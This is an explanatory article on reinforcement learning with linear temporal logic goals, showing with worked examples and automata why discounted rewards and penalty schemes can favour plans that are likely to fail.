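# Why discounted reward fails for goals that must hold forever, and how to plan beyond a short horizon in reinforcement learning

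## What is an infinite-horizon goal, and how is a learning agent told to pursue one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action, then observes the resulting state of the world and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use this method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

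A goal has an infinite horizon when success depends on the agent's whole unending future. For example, a patrol robot might have to keep returning to each of two stations for as long as it runs, and never enter a certain room. Unlike a chess game, this task has no natural end. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation introduced in the 1970s for verifying computer systems, can express such goals exactly. But a reinforcement learning agent needs rewards, and the usual discounted sum gives less and less weight to later ones. The plan with the largest sum can therefore be one that will probably, or even certainly, break the goal.

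### States, actions and discounted sums

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case the choice depends only on the current state, but in general it can depend on the whole history and may be random. An MDP and a policy together produce an infinite sequence of states and actions, called a run.

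Now attach a reward to every step. The total reward is the natural thing to maximise, but it breaks down on an infinite run: an agent that earns 1 at every step collects infinity, and so does an agent that earns 1 at every tenth step. Discounting repairs this. Pick a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, and multiply a reward's weight by γ for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

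This sum is the discounted return, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. At that γ, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale on which future rewards still matter.

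Discounting is the default partly because it keeps the sum of rewards finite and partly because it makes value estimates converge. Many learning algorithms rest on the Bellman update, which replaces the estimated value of an action with the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state (averaged over the possible next states). When the update is applied to two different sets of estimates, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. The estimates therefore converge from any starting point, and Chen and colleagues prove that after k updates the error is at most γᵏ times its initial size. At γ = 0.99, about 460 updates guarantee a hundredfold reduction.

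The main alternative is the limit-average reward, which is the expected reward per step over the first T steps as T grows without bound. This is also finite, and it separates the two agents above (1 against 0.1). But it has no factor γ to shrink the errors. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that the basic form of repeated Bellman updates need not converge for average reward. They add that average-reward algorithms need to know, or assume, whether every policy ends up in one recurring group of states or whether there can be several. A learner in an unknown environment does not know this, and the discounted theory does not require it.

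In some problems γ describes something real, such as the interest that money earns or the chance that a machine breaks down. If the machine breaks down with probability 1 − γ at every step, the discounted sum equals the expected total reward before the breakdown. In other problems γ only keeps the sums finite. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls discounting a simple and elegant way to keep values bounded, but says that one should verify that it is appropriate. Discounting is not obviously appropriate for a patrol that never ends.

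### Writing the goal down

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use a small world where an agent moves around a flat area with three circular zones, one yellow, one red and one blue. The propositions y, r and b are each true whenever the agent is in the zone of the matching colour. Each state is labelled with the set of propositions true there, so each run yields an infinite sequence of labels, such as nothing, nothing, yellow, nothing, red, and so on. An LTL formula is either true or false of such a sequence.

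Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and") and with four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds eventually, now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds always, from now on.
- ψ U φ: φ holds at some point, and ψ holds at every step until then.

The goal "cycle between yellow and red forever and never touch blue" becomes

GF(y ∧ XF r) ∧ G ¬b

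In the formula, y ∧ XF r is true when the agent is in yellow and will be in red at some later step. GF in front of a condition means that it holds infinitely often, so after every step it will hold again. G ¬b means that the agent is never in blue. The formula doesn't limit how long a lap may take, so an agent can satisfy it with laps of ten steps or ten thousand, or even if every lap is slower than the one before.

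Simpler goals use the same operators. Yang, Littman and Carbin, in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three classic control exercises. Mountain-Car is a reaching goal, F goal, because a car has to get to a target. Cart-Pole is a safety goal, G up, because a pole has to stay balanced. Pendulum-Swing-Up is a stabilising goal, FG up, because a pendulum has to reach the upright position and stay there. The yellow-red-blue goal has a safety part, G ¬b, but its other part differs from all three exercises because the agent has to keep cycling. It can't finish by reaching a place, as in Mountain-Car, or hold still once stable, as in Pendulum-Swing-Up.

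### Success is a probability, and no finite run settles it

Where chance plays a role, the same policy may fulfil the formula on one run and break it on the next. The true objective is therefore the satisfaction probability: the probability that a run produced by the policy fulfils the formula. An optimal policy is one for which this number is as high as it can be. Speed does not enter into it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that is sure to make progress on its goal once every ten steps, forever, with a policy that makes progress at every step but has a 0.5 probability of failing altogether. The slow policy is better, because it has satisfaction probability 1 and the fast one has 0.5. (The "omega-regular objectives" of the title are all the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check.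 Every LTL formula is one.)

The agent cannot observe this objective, even for a single run. If it has completed a million laps without touching blue, it may still touch blue on the next lap or stop going to red. One step in blue refutes the yellow-red-blue formula, but no finite run can confirm it. Reaching the goal confirms F goal, but no amount of waiting refutes it. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute FG y, because the agent might afterwards stay in yellow forever or stay out of it forever. Only the formulas that Yang and colleagues call finitary, such as a ∧ X a ("a now and at the next step"), can be settled in a known number of steps.

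So a trainer can never reward the agent for having met the goal. As Voloshin and colleagues observe, a finite part of a run can provide evidence of success but not proof. The trainer has to reward something that happens along the way.

### An automaton that tracks progress

That something is progress through a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that processes the run's labels one at a time. Some states in a Büchi automaton are accepting, and the automaton accepts a run exactly when the run visits accepting states infinitely often. Four states are enough for the yellow-red-blue goal. The table uses the state numbers of Voloshin and colleagues and is for the case where yellow and red do not overlap. Each entry under a label is the next state.

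| State | Meaning | blue | red | yellow | no colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start; accepting | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | red is due | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | red is done, yellow is due | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | sink: the agent has touched blue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Starting in state 1, the automaton reads the labels "nothing, red, nothing, yellow, nothing" and moves through states 2, 0, 0, 1 and 2. It stays in state 1 for only one step and returns only after another full lap, so visiting state 1 infinitely often means completing infinitely many laps. After a single blue label, the automaton never visits state 1 again.

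The laps in the table go red then yellow, although the formula mentions yellow first. The order makes no difference on an infinite run. If the run keeps reaching yellow and later red forever, it visits both colours infinitely often, so a lap can be counted from either one.

This automaton is deterministic because, in each state, the label determines the next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG y. If one did, we could give it yellow labels until it visited an accepting state, which it must eventually do because staying in yellow forever is a success. We could then give it one label without yellow, followed by yellow labels until it next visited an accepting state, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this run because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but the run fails FG y because the agent keeps leaving yellow.

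The usual solution is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an initial part and a deterministic accepting part, which contains all the accepting states and has no exit. Jump transitions lead from the initial part to the accepting part without reading a label, and the agent decides when to use them. For FG y, Voloshin and colleagues give an automaton with three states. It starts in state 0 and stays there until the agent jumps to state 1, which is accepting. It remains in state 1 as long as the labels are yellow, and the first label without yellow sends it to state 2, a sink.

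A jump commits the agent to staying in yellow from then on. The agent must jump eventually to reach an accepting state, but the run fails if it jumps too early. Waiting a little longer does no harm.

Hahn and colleagues explain that the right choice in a general nondeterministic automaton can depend on future labels, which the agent does not have. They build the limit-deterministic automaton so that the agent can choose well from what has happened so far. Deterministic Rabin automata would avoid choices, but their acceptance condition requires visiting some states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. The Büchi condition has only the first requirement, so it is easier to turn into a reward, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) prefers it for that reason.

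### The product MDP and its end components

The agent needs the automaton's state to remember where it has been. For example, suppose a corridor has a yellow cell at the left end, a red cell at the right end, and a plain cell in the middle where the agent starts. To keep visiting both ends, the agent should turn left in the middle if it has just been to red and right if it has just been to yellow. A deterministic policy whose only input is the current cell turns the same way every time, so it never reaches both ends.

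The product MDP solves this by running the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a next cell with the usual probabilities, and the automaton moves according to the label of that cell. (A jump, where one is available, is an extra action that changes only the automaton's half of the pair.) The corridor gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and a lap looks like this:

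(red, 0) → (middle, 0) → (yellow, 1) → (middle, 2) → (red, 0)

The middle cell now appears as two different states, so a policy can assign a different action to each. In general, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current product state attains the maximum satisfaction probability on the product MDP. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) starts from this result. The agent can store the current automaton state and update it at every step, so nobody has to build the product in advance. Translating the formula into a limit-deterministic automaton and then forming the product MDP remains the standard approach, according to *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026).

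Success in the product MDP can be described using end components. An end component is a set of states, with certain permitted actions in each, where no permitted action can lead out of the set and permitted actions can take the agent from any state in the set to any other. An agent can therefore stay in an end component forever. The four product states of the lap form an end component.

End components matter because, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, a lemma used in *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008). A run achieves the goal when it visits accepting states infinitely often. So, with probability 1, a run succeeds exactly when it settles in an end component and keeps returning to accepting states there.

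Staying inside an end component that contains an accepting state does not guarantee that the accepting state recurs. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) warns that such a component can contain smaller end components with no accepting state. In the corridor, (red, 0) and (middle, 0) form one of these, because the agent can shuttle between red and the middle forever without finishing a lap. However, Hahn and colleagues cite a theorem that once the agent has entered an end component, some strategy keeps it there forever and takes it through every state and permitted action with probability 1. The maximum satisfaction probability is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting state, which reduces a question about infinite runs to one about reaching a set of states.

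The permitted actions must have no chance at all of leading out, because even a small risk adds up when the agent takes it forever. Suppose the middle cell is slippery, and each crossing carries a 1% risk of sliding into blue. The lap is then no longer an end component. The agent survives a hundred crossings with probability 0.37 and a thousand with probability 0.00004, and if it keeps going it ends up in blue with probability 1. Every policy in this corridor has satisfaction probability 0, even though any single lap will very likely go well.

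### The obvious recipe

With known transition probabilities, a computer can find the end components by graph algorithms and then maximise the chance of reaching a good one. A reinforcement learner does not know the probabilities and has to work from rewards. The obvious recipe is to pay a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 at all other times, and to have the agent maximise the expected discounted sum:

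E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(automaton in an accepting state at step t) ]

Published methods use close variants of it. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), the agent receives a positive reward for reaching an accepting state that is currently due, and a reward at or near zero otherwise.

The recipe has several advantages. A run fulfils the formula exactly when it collects infinitely many 1s. The reward depends only on the current product state, so any standard algorithm can use it, and the discount keeps the sum finite. In the corridor without the slippery floor, the recipe also ranks the policies correctly. At γ = 0.99, an agent that runs laps has a return of about 25.6. An agent that shuttles between red and the middle and an agent that walks straight into blue each have a return of 1, which comes from the start state alone.

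Still, unlike the satisfaction probability, the discounted sum depends on how soon the 1s come and how close together they are. Voloshin and colleagues reject ordinary discounting because the policy with the highest sum can be more likely to fail than another policy, though they grant that discounting seems reasonable at first glance.

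## Why does a discounted return prefer a plan that is more likely to fail?

In the plain corridor, the recipe ranked the policies correctly because the failing ones collected almost no reward. In other environments, a failing plan can collect a lot of reward, and two plans that both succeed can collect very different amounts.

Consider plans of a simple shape. With probability p the run succeeds: the agent makes its first accepting visit at step k and then comes back to an accepting state every m steps, forever. With probability 1 − p the run fails. A successful run has the discounted return

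γᵏ + γᵏ⁺ᵐ + γᵏ⁺²ᵐ + … = γᵏ / (1 − γᵐ)

and the expected return of the whole plan is

p · γᵏ / (1 − γᵐ) + (1 − p) · W

where W is the average return of the failing runs. The satisfaction probability has the same form, except that a successful run counts 1 and a failing run counts 0, which leaves just p.

If all the plans have the same k and m, and their failing runs earn nothing, both measures rank the plans in the same order. Otherwise, a plan with a lower p can have a higher return if its successful runs visit accepting states more often (a smaller m) or start visiting them sooner (a smaller k), or if its failing runs earn more before they fail (a larger W).

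The examples in this section assume an agent that knows the exact value of every action, so the learning algorithm is not at fault. Training a real agent for longer would only make it choose the wrong plan more reliably.

### How often the visits come

Voloshin and colleagues isolate the effect of frequency with a single choice between two actions. Action A leads for certain to a loop in which the agent is in an accepting state at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop in which the agent is in an accepting state at every step, and otherwise to a dead end with no accepting state. The satisfaction probability is 1 for A and α for B. The returns are

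A: 1 / (1 − γ²)

B: α / (1 − γ)

(These sums start at the first accepting visit. Under both actions it comes one step after the choice, so counting from the choice itself would multiply both returns by γ and leave their order alone.)

At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, A has a return of about 50 and B has a return of 90. An agent that maximises the return therefore chooses B, accepting a one-in-ten chance of total failure for twice as many visits, even though the goal doesn't require the extra visits. Mixing the two actions doesn't help. If the agent takes A with probability β, its return is about 50β + 90(1 − β), which is highest when β = 0.

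Because 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher return exactly when

α > 1 / (1 + γ)

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.5025, so B wins with any chance of success that is slightly better than even.

Voloshin and colleagues call this "catastrophic myopic behavior" and state that B has the higher return for every γ once α exceeds 1/2. Their formula supports only a weaker claim, because the threshold 1/(1 + γ) is above 1/2 for every γ below 1 and approaches 1/2 only as γ approaches 1. With α = 0.9, B has the higher return only if γ is above 0.11. At γ = 0.1, A has a return of 1.010 and B has a return of 1.000, so the agent makes the right choice. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) reuses the example with α = 0.99 and correctly states that B has the higher return when γ is between 0.01 and 1.

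"Myopic" is an odd word for this failure, because in this example an agent chooses well when it looks one step ahead and badly when it looks a hundred steps ahead. When γ is close to 0, practically only the first accepting visit counts, and A is sure to produce it. B's advantage is the additional visits that come later, which count more as γ rises.

A small γ still doesn't solve the problem. For any γ above 0, the threshold 1/(1 + γ) is below 1, so B still wins for some α between the threshold and 1. Voloshin and colleagues' broader conclusion, that no single γ is safe in every environment, still holds after the correction.

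The example is also a mild one, because A's loop is only half as fast as B's. Suppose the certain plan makes a visit every m steps and the risky plan makes one every n steps, with n smaller than m. The risky plan has the higher return when its chance of success exceeds

(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γᵐ)

As γ approaches 1, this ratio approaches n/m, which can be arbitrarily small. In the comparison by Hahn and colleagues from the introduction, with γ = 0.99, the plan that is certain to succeed makes progress every ten steps and has a return of 10.5, while the fast plan fails half the time and has a return of 50. The fast plan would still have the higher return if its chance of success were only 0.11.

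A patrol robot could face the same trade-off when choosing between two corridors. The short one allows a lap every 4 steps, but it lies behind a door that has a 0.85 probability of jamming and trapping the robot permanently. The long one is always open and allows a lap every 40 steps. If the first lap ends at the same time in both corridors and discounting starts from then, the expected return is 0.15 × 25.4 = 3.8 for the short corridor and 3.0 for the long one. A robot that maximizes discounted return therefore chooses the short corridor.

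Hahn and colleagues published an example of this kind, called riskReward, five years before Voloshin and colleagues did. It has four cells and the goal G ¬b ∧ GF g, which means never being in a blue cell and being in a green cell infinitely often. One action in the initial cell leads to certain success. The other leads with probability p to a green cell where rewards come twice as often as under the safe action, and otherwise the run fails. If every accepting transition of the automaton earns the same positive reward and everything else earns 0, the risky action has the higher average reward per step when p is above 1/2. Hahn and colleagues add that this action also maximises the discounted return when the discount factor is large, a condition that the later version by Voloshin and colleagues omits.

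They used the example to dispute a 2014 claim by Sadigh and colleagues, who had derived rewards and penalties from a Rabin automaton. The claim was that if some policy satisfies a goal with probability 1, then rewards, penalties and a discount factor can be chosen so that every policy with the highest return also satisfies it with probability 1, and that the same rewards and penalties work for all larger discount factors. In riskReward, some policy does satisfy the goal with probability 1, but the automaton marks no transition for a penalty, and bringing γ closer to 1 favours the risky action.

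### How soon the visits start

Now let both plans make visits equally often, so that only the starting time differs. The certain plan needs k steps before its loop begins. The risky plan starts at once but works only with probability p. The factor 1/(1 − γᵐ) is the same for both and cancels, so the risky plan has the higher return when

p > γᵏ

At γ = 0.99, this threshold falls to 0.90 for a wait of 10 steps, 0.37 for 100 steps, and 0.007 for 500 steps. A robot that could reach a perfectly safe patrol route by driving for 100 steps will instead choose a plan that starts immediately but fails six times out of ten.

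This problem also affects the simplest temporal goal, F goal, where the agent has to reach a target once. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that a run that first reaches the target at step k scores γᵏ under discounting, whereas the goal itself assigns 1 to every run that ever reaches it.

A discounted return can rank a plan that is more likely to fail above a safer one when it discounts the two plans by different amounts. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this for temporal goals in episodes that end after at most H steps, with a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected return is γᴴ times the satisfaction probability. This factor is the same for every plan, so the ranking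 is correct for any γ above 0. But trainers commonly end an episode as soon as the agent has succeeded or can no longer succeed. A success at step T then scores γᵀ, so earlier successes count for more.

Suppose γ = 0.99, one plan is certain to succeed at step 100, and another succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.5. With early stopping, the certain plan scores 0.37 and the risky plan scores 0.45. With a fixed length of 100 steps, the certain plan scores higher, because its score stays at 0.37 while the risky plan's drops to 0.18.

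Adalat and colleagues also bound how much discounting can lower a plan's score. With early stopping, the discounted score lies between γᴴ times the satisfaction probability and the satisfaction probability itself. So for H = 100 and γ = 0.99, the score is at least about 37% of the satisfaction probability. This lower bound exists only because the episodes end. An unending run has no H, so a plan that is certain to succeed can score arbitrarily close to 0 if its reward comes late enough.

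A larger γ helps with delay. At γ = 0.999, the threshold for a wait of 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90, so the gamble is preferred only if it is fairly likely to succeed. But a larger γ makes the problem with frequency worse, so there may be no good value of γ when a choice involves both.

If A's loop in the example of Voloshin and colleagues made its visits on the second step of each cycle instead of the first, A's return would be γ/(1 − γ²), and B would win when α > γ/(1 + γ). This threshold is below 1/2 for every γ below 1, so B would win whenever α exceeds 1/2, whatever γ is. That claim is too strong for the original example, where a small γ can favor A. It holds here because A's first visit comes later than B's.

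### Visits that stop

In the examples so far, a failing run earned nothing. Now compare two plans in which nothing is left to chance. In the first, the agent is in an accepting state at each of the first 69 steps and never again. In the second, it makes no accepting visit during the first 69 steps and is in an accepting state at every step from then on. The first plan has satisfaction probability 0 and the second has satisfaction probability 1. At γ = 0.99 their returns are

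(1 − γ⁶⁹) / (1 − γ) = 50.02

γ⁶⁹ / (1 − γ) = 49.98

The plan that is certain to fail has a slightly higher discounted return. In general, n temporary visits return more than waiting n steps and then succeeding permanently when γⁿ is below 1/2, which first happens at n = 69 for γ = 0.99. This is the worst possible ranking error, because the preferred plan satisfies the goal with probability 0 and the other plan satisfies it with probability 1.

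The good plan loses partly because it starts late, but delay alone can't explain the result. If only successful runs earned reward, the good plan would win by 49.98 to 0. It also loses because the agent receives a reward for each accepting visit when it happens and keeps it even if the visits later stop. The Büchi condition gives no such partial credit. A run with 69 accepting visits, or a billion, fails just as a run with none does.

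The effect also appears without any difference in delay or frequency. Suppose one plan has a 0.5 chance of entering, immediately, a loop with a visit at every step, and otherwise ends in a dead end without a single visit. Its return at γ = 0.99 is 50. Another plan makes 20 visits in a row for certain. After that it has a 0.4 chance of continuing in the same way forever, and otherwise it too ends in a dead end. Its return is

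18.2 + 0.4 × 81.8 = 50.9

Successful runs of the two plans are identical, with a visit at every step from the beginning. The second plan is less likely to succeed, but it has the higher discounted return because its failures happen later, after the run has already earned 18.2.

Hahn and colleagues included this pattern when they tested their own reward scheme, in one of the models, called deferred. The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but leads to an end component with none. The second has none until it reaches an accepting end component, where the agent can succeed forever.

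Under ordinary discounting, the length of the chains would determine which one has the higher return. If each takes 20 steps and the final loop then earns a reward at every step, the chain that fails has the higher return at γ = 0.9 (8.8 to 1.2), and the chain that succeeds has the higher return at γ = 0.99 (81.8 to 18.2). A designer who doesn't know how long temporary success can last in an environment can't tell which case applies.

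### Which of these failures is short-sighted?

Of the three causes, only delay makes the agent short-sighted in the everyday sense of giving up a better future for something sooner. Frequency causes the opposite mistake, in which the agent gives the distant future a lot of weight and takes a risk now to have more visits there. When the visits stop, the main error is counting them at all, although discounting makes this error worse by shrinking the later rewards that would outweigh those visits.

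The next table shows how the examples depend on γ.

| When does the worse plan have the higher return? | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: a gamble on visits at every step beats certain visits at every second step if its chance of success is above | 0.526 | 0.5025 | 0.50025 |
| Delay: a gamble on immediate success beats certain success after 100 steps if its chance of success is above | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
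| Visits that stop: temporary visits beat an equally long wait followed by permanent success if their number is at least | 7 | 69 | 693 |

A higher γ makes the errors in the last two rows rarer and the error in the first row slightly more common. The discounted return measures how often and how soon the agent visits accepting states, but the goal depends only on whether the visits ever stop.

Some designers care about speed and welcome part of this behaviour. *Discounted LTL* is a variant of the logic that builds the preference for earlier satisfaction into the goal itself, and *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) describes this preference as desirable where promptness matters. Jackermeier and Abate also keep ordinary discounting on purpose. They point out that an objective that ignores time gives the same score to every policy that eventually reaches a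 target, however many steps it takes. They argue that in practice people often prefer a more efficient policy, even if its satisfaction probability is slightly lower. They acknowledge that their objective does not guarantee the highest satisfaction probability, but they expect it to generally lead to a high one.

This is a reasonable position for many robot tasks, but it assumes the loss in success probability will be slight, which depends on the environment. The discounted return doesn't limit how much probability of success the agent will give up for speed. At γ = 0.99, the same objective that saves a robot a few unnecessary steps also makes it choose a door that jams 85% of the time. Discounting does little harm if the environment contains no such gambles, but a designer who can't rule them out can't be sure of that.

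Researchers in automated planning faced a similar question for tasks with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. A planner can accept a higher risk of failure for a lower-cost route, or it can minimise the risk first. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) say the right choice depends on how bad failure would be, and give an example of each case.

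In the first example given by Kolobov and colleagues, someone remembers on the day of a concert that it takes place in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time but is very expensive. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveller may well miss the connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so it is rational to take the regular flight. The second example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where failure can mean death and the climbers may regard its cost as infinite. Every plan carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost, and comparing expected costs can't help the climbers choose. Kolobov and colleagues propose to maximise the probability of reaching the goal first, and to use cost only to choose among the plans that achieve this maximum.

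An objective that maximises satisfaction probability puts avoiding failure first, as the Everest planner does, and could likewise use speed only to break ties. The discounted recipe treats every task like the concert. It assigns failure a finite loss, whose size the designer may never have considered. An agent that enters a dead end loses only the visits it would otherwise have made, which are worth at most 100 in total at γ = 0.99.

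## Why do penalties for the forbidden region not make the plan safe?

Under the plain recipe, an agent that enters the forbidden region loses only its future visits. Subtracting a penalty when the agent enters doesn't reliably fix this, because the size needed to keep the agent out depends on probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know. In some environments, no size gives the best plan.

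### Two loops and a crossing

Here is an invented example with numbers that are easy to check. A robot has to visit region A again and again and never enter region B. It chooses once between two loops, and each loop begins with a visit to A. On the slow loop, the robot visits A every 10 steps and cannot enter B. On the fast loop, it is in A at every step, but each step also carries a probability h of crashing into B, after which it earns nothing more. The returns are

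slow loop: 1 / (1 − γ¹⁰)

fast loop: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

At γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, the slow loop has a return of 10.5 and the fast loop has a return of 91. The fast loop runs for 1,000 steps on average before it crashes, which is ten times the effective horizon, so the crash hardly lowers its return. But it eventually crashes with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0, compared with 1 for the slow loop.

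A penalty C at the moment of the crash lowers the fast loop's return by C times the expected discounted number of crashes, which is γh / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

| Crash probability per step (h) | Fast loop's return without a penalty | Expected discounted crashes | The slow loop wins if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.497 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 0.0901 | 894 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 0.0098 | 9,034 |
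| 0.00001 | 99.9 | 0.00099 | 90,436 |

For small h, the required penalty is roughly 0.9/h, although the robot is certain to crash eventually in every row. A designer who doesn't know h can't calculate C, and short trials can easily miss the danger. At h = 0.0001, a robot on the fast loop survives a 1,000-step trial with probability 0.90.

Even an enormous penalty can fail, because the best plan may itself involve some risk. Suppose the robot can reach the loops only by a crossing that carries a 1% risk of a crash. A crash there would happen at the same time as the first visit otherwise would, so discounting affects both equally. The robot can also stay where it is forever and earn 0. The best plan is to cross and take the slow loop, which succeeds with probability 0.99.

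Crossing for the slow loop is worth more than staying put only if

0.99 × 10.46 − 0.01 × C > 0

which means that C must be below about 1,035. At h = 0.001 there is a narrow range that works, from 894 to 1,035. At h = 0.0001 there is none, because the robot prefers the slow loop to the fast one only if C is above 9,034. With a penalty below about 4,975, it crosses and takes the fast loop. With a larger one, it never sets out. Both plans have satisfaction probability 0, so at γ = 0.99 every possible penalty produces a plan that is certain to fail, even though another plan succeeds 99% of the time.

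### Counting crashes is not the same as ruling them out

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a general reason for this in its introduction and proposes a discounted temporal logic as the remedy. A reward function can penalize the expected discounted number of visits to bad states, but the designer cares about the probability of zero visits, and the first quantity is not a substitute for the second.

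They differ in two ways. First, a count makes ten visits ten times as bad as one. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 probability of entering a bad state once, and another has a 0.02 probability of getting stuck there for ten steps. Even without discounting, the expected numbers of visits are 0.1 and 0.2, so a penalty per visit favours the first plan, which is five times as likely to break the rule. The designer can easily fix this by applying the penalty only once, because the automaton records the first violation.

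Discounting is the harder problem. In the example above, a 1% risk on the next step has an expected discounted penalty of 0.0099 × C. The fast loop at h = 0.0001 has one of 0.0098 × C, although it ends in a crash with probability 1. Because these penalties are almost the same, no value of C makes the robot accept the small one-time risk but refuse a certain crash at some unknown later time.

### The first reward scheme for full LTL

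*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) was the first attempt to turn arbitrary LTL formulas into rewards for a learning agent, and it used penalties. It translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs, each containing a good set and a bad set of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

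The scheme derives its rewards directly from this condition. For each pair, the agent receives a fixed positive reward in the good set, a fixed negative reward in the bad set and 0 elsewhere, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest discounted return. A graph algorithm then checks whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter C. Moves were unreliable. For example, "upper right" took the agent right with probability 0.4, up with probability 0.4, and otherwise left it in place. The automaton had a single pair, the rewards were +500 and −500, and γ was 0.98. After 600 trials of 200 steps each, the agent had learned a policy that satisfies the formula. This is encouraging, but that grid had a safe route, and one success doesn't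 prove that the method works elsewhere.

Their 2014 theorem, discussed in the previous section, was meant to show this. The riskReward example already contradicts it, but the automaton in that example imposes no penalties. Hahn and colleagues gave a second counterexample in which the penalties apply and drive the agent into the forbidden region.

It is a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The cell beside it, in the same row, has the label g₀. The other cell in the starting column has the label g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden (label b). The goal is

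(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b

so the agent has to end up staying in the g₀ cell or staying in the g₁ cell, without ever touching the forbidden one. In every cell it has two actions. "Rest" keeps it where it is. "Go" takes it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p.

Going once and then resting succeeds with probability 1, because the first move leads to g₀ or g₁, and either is acceptable.

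The automaton has two pairs, one for each way of succeeding, and they produce these rewards:

| Where the agent is | Reward under the first pair | Reward under the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| start | negative | negative |
| g₀ cell | positive | negative |
| g₁ cell | negative | positive |
| forbidden cell, and ever after | 0 | 0 |

An agent that learns from the first pair and lands in the g₁ cell could rest there and succeed, but it would receive the penalty at every step forever. If it goes, it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and has another chance of reaching g₀. With probability p it enters the forbidden cell, where the penalties stop. Going therefore has the higher return whatever the size of the penalty, and a larger penalty strengthens the incentive to go.

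The agent's success probability x under this policy follows from one equation. It reaches g₀ directly with probability p, and otherwise gets back to the start with probability 1 − p:

x = p + (1 − p)² · x

The solution is x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the second pair gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both are 2/3, so under this scheme the agent fails a third of the time at a task it could complete with certainty.

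Extending the penalty to the forbidden cell, in place of the zero in the last row, wouldn't help. The agent would then receive the same penalty at every step whether it rested in g₁ or was trapped, and going would still offer a chance of reaching g₀. The problem is that each reward function counts success under the other pair as failure.

The grid is also a counterexample to a step in the published proof. Sadigh and colleagues rely on a proposition that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 only if a single pair fits every set of states in which a run can settle. They omit its proof, saying that it follows readily from their definition. But the definition is weaker than the proposition, because it lets different runs succeed through different pairs, as they do under the perfect plan here.

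### Can better numbers rescue the Rabin rewards?

*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proved that no less direct choice of rewards works with the same automaton either, if the reward depends only on the automaton, with no additional memory. The result covers discounted reward, average reward and several other ways of adding up rewards.

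For example, an agent at a hub goes to the left or right room, comes back, and chooses again, forever. Its goal is to eventually stop visiting at least one of the rooms for good. Always going left succeeds, and so does always going right, so a faithful reward must give both policies the highest return, at least up to an arbitrarily small error. But if both choices at the hub are optimal for a discounted sum, tossing a coin at every visit is optimal too. With probability 1, an agent that does this keeps visiting both rooms forever and so fails.

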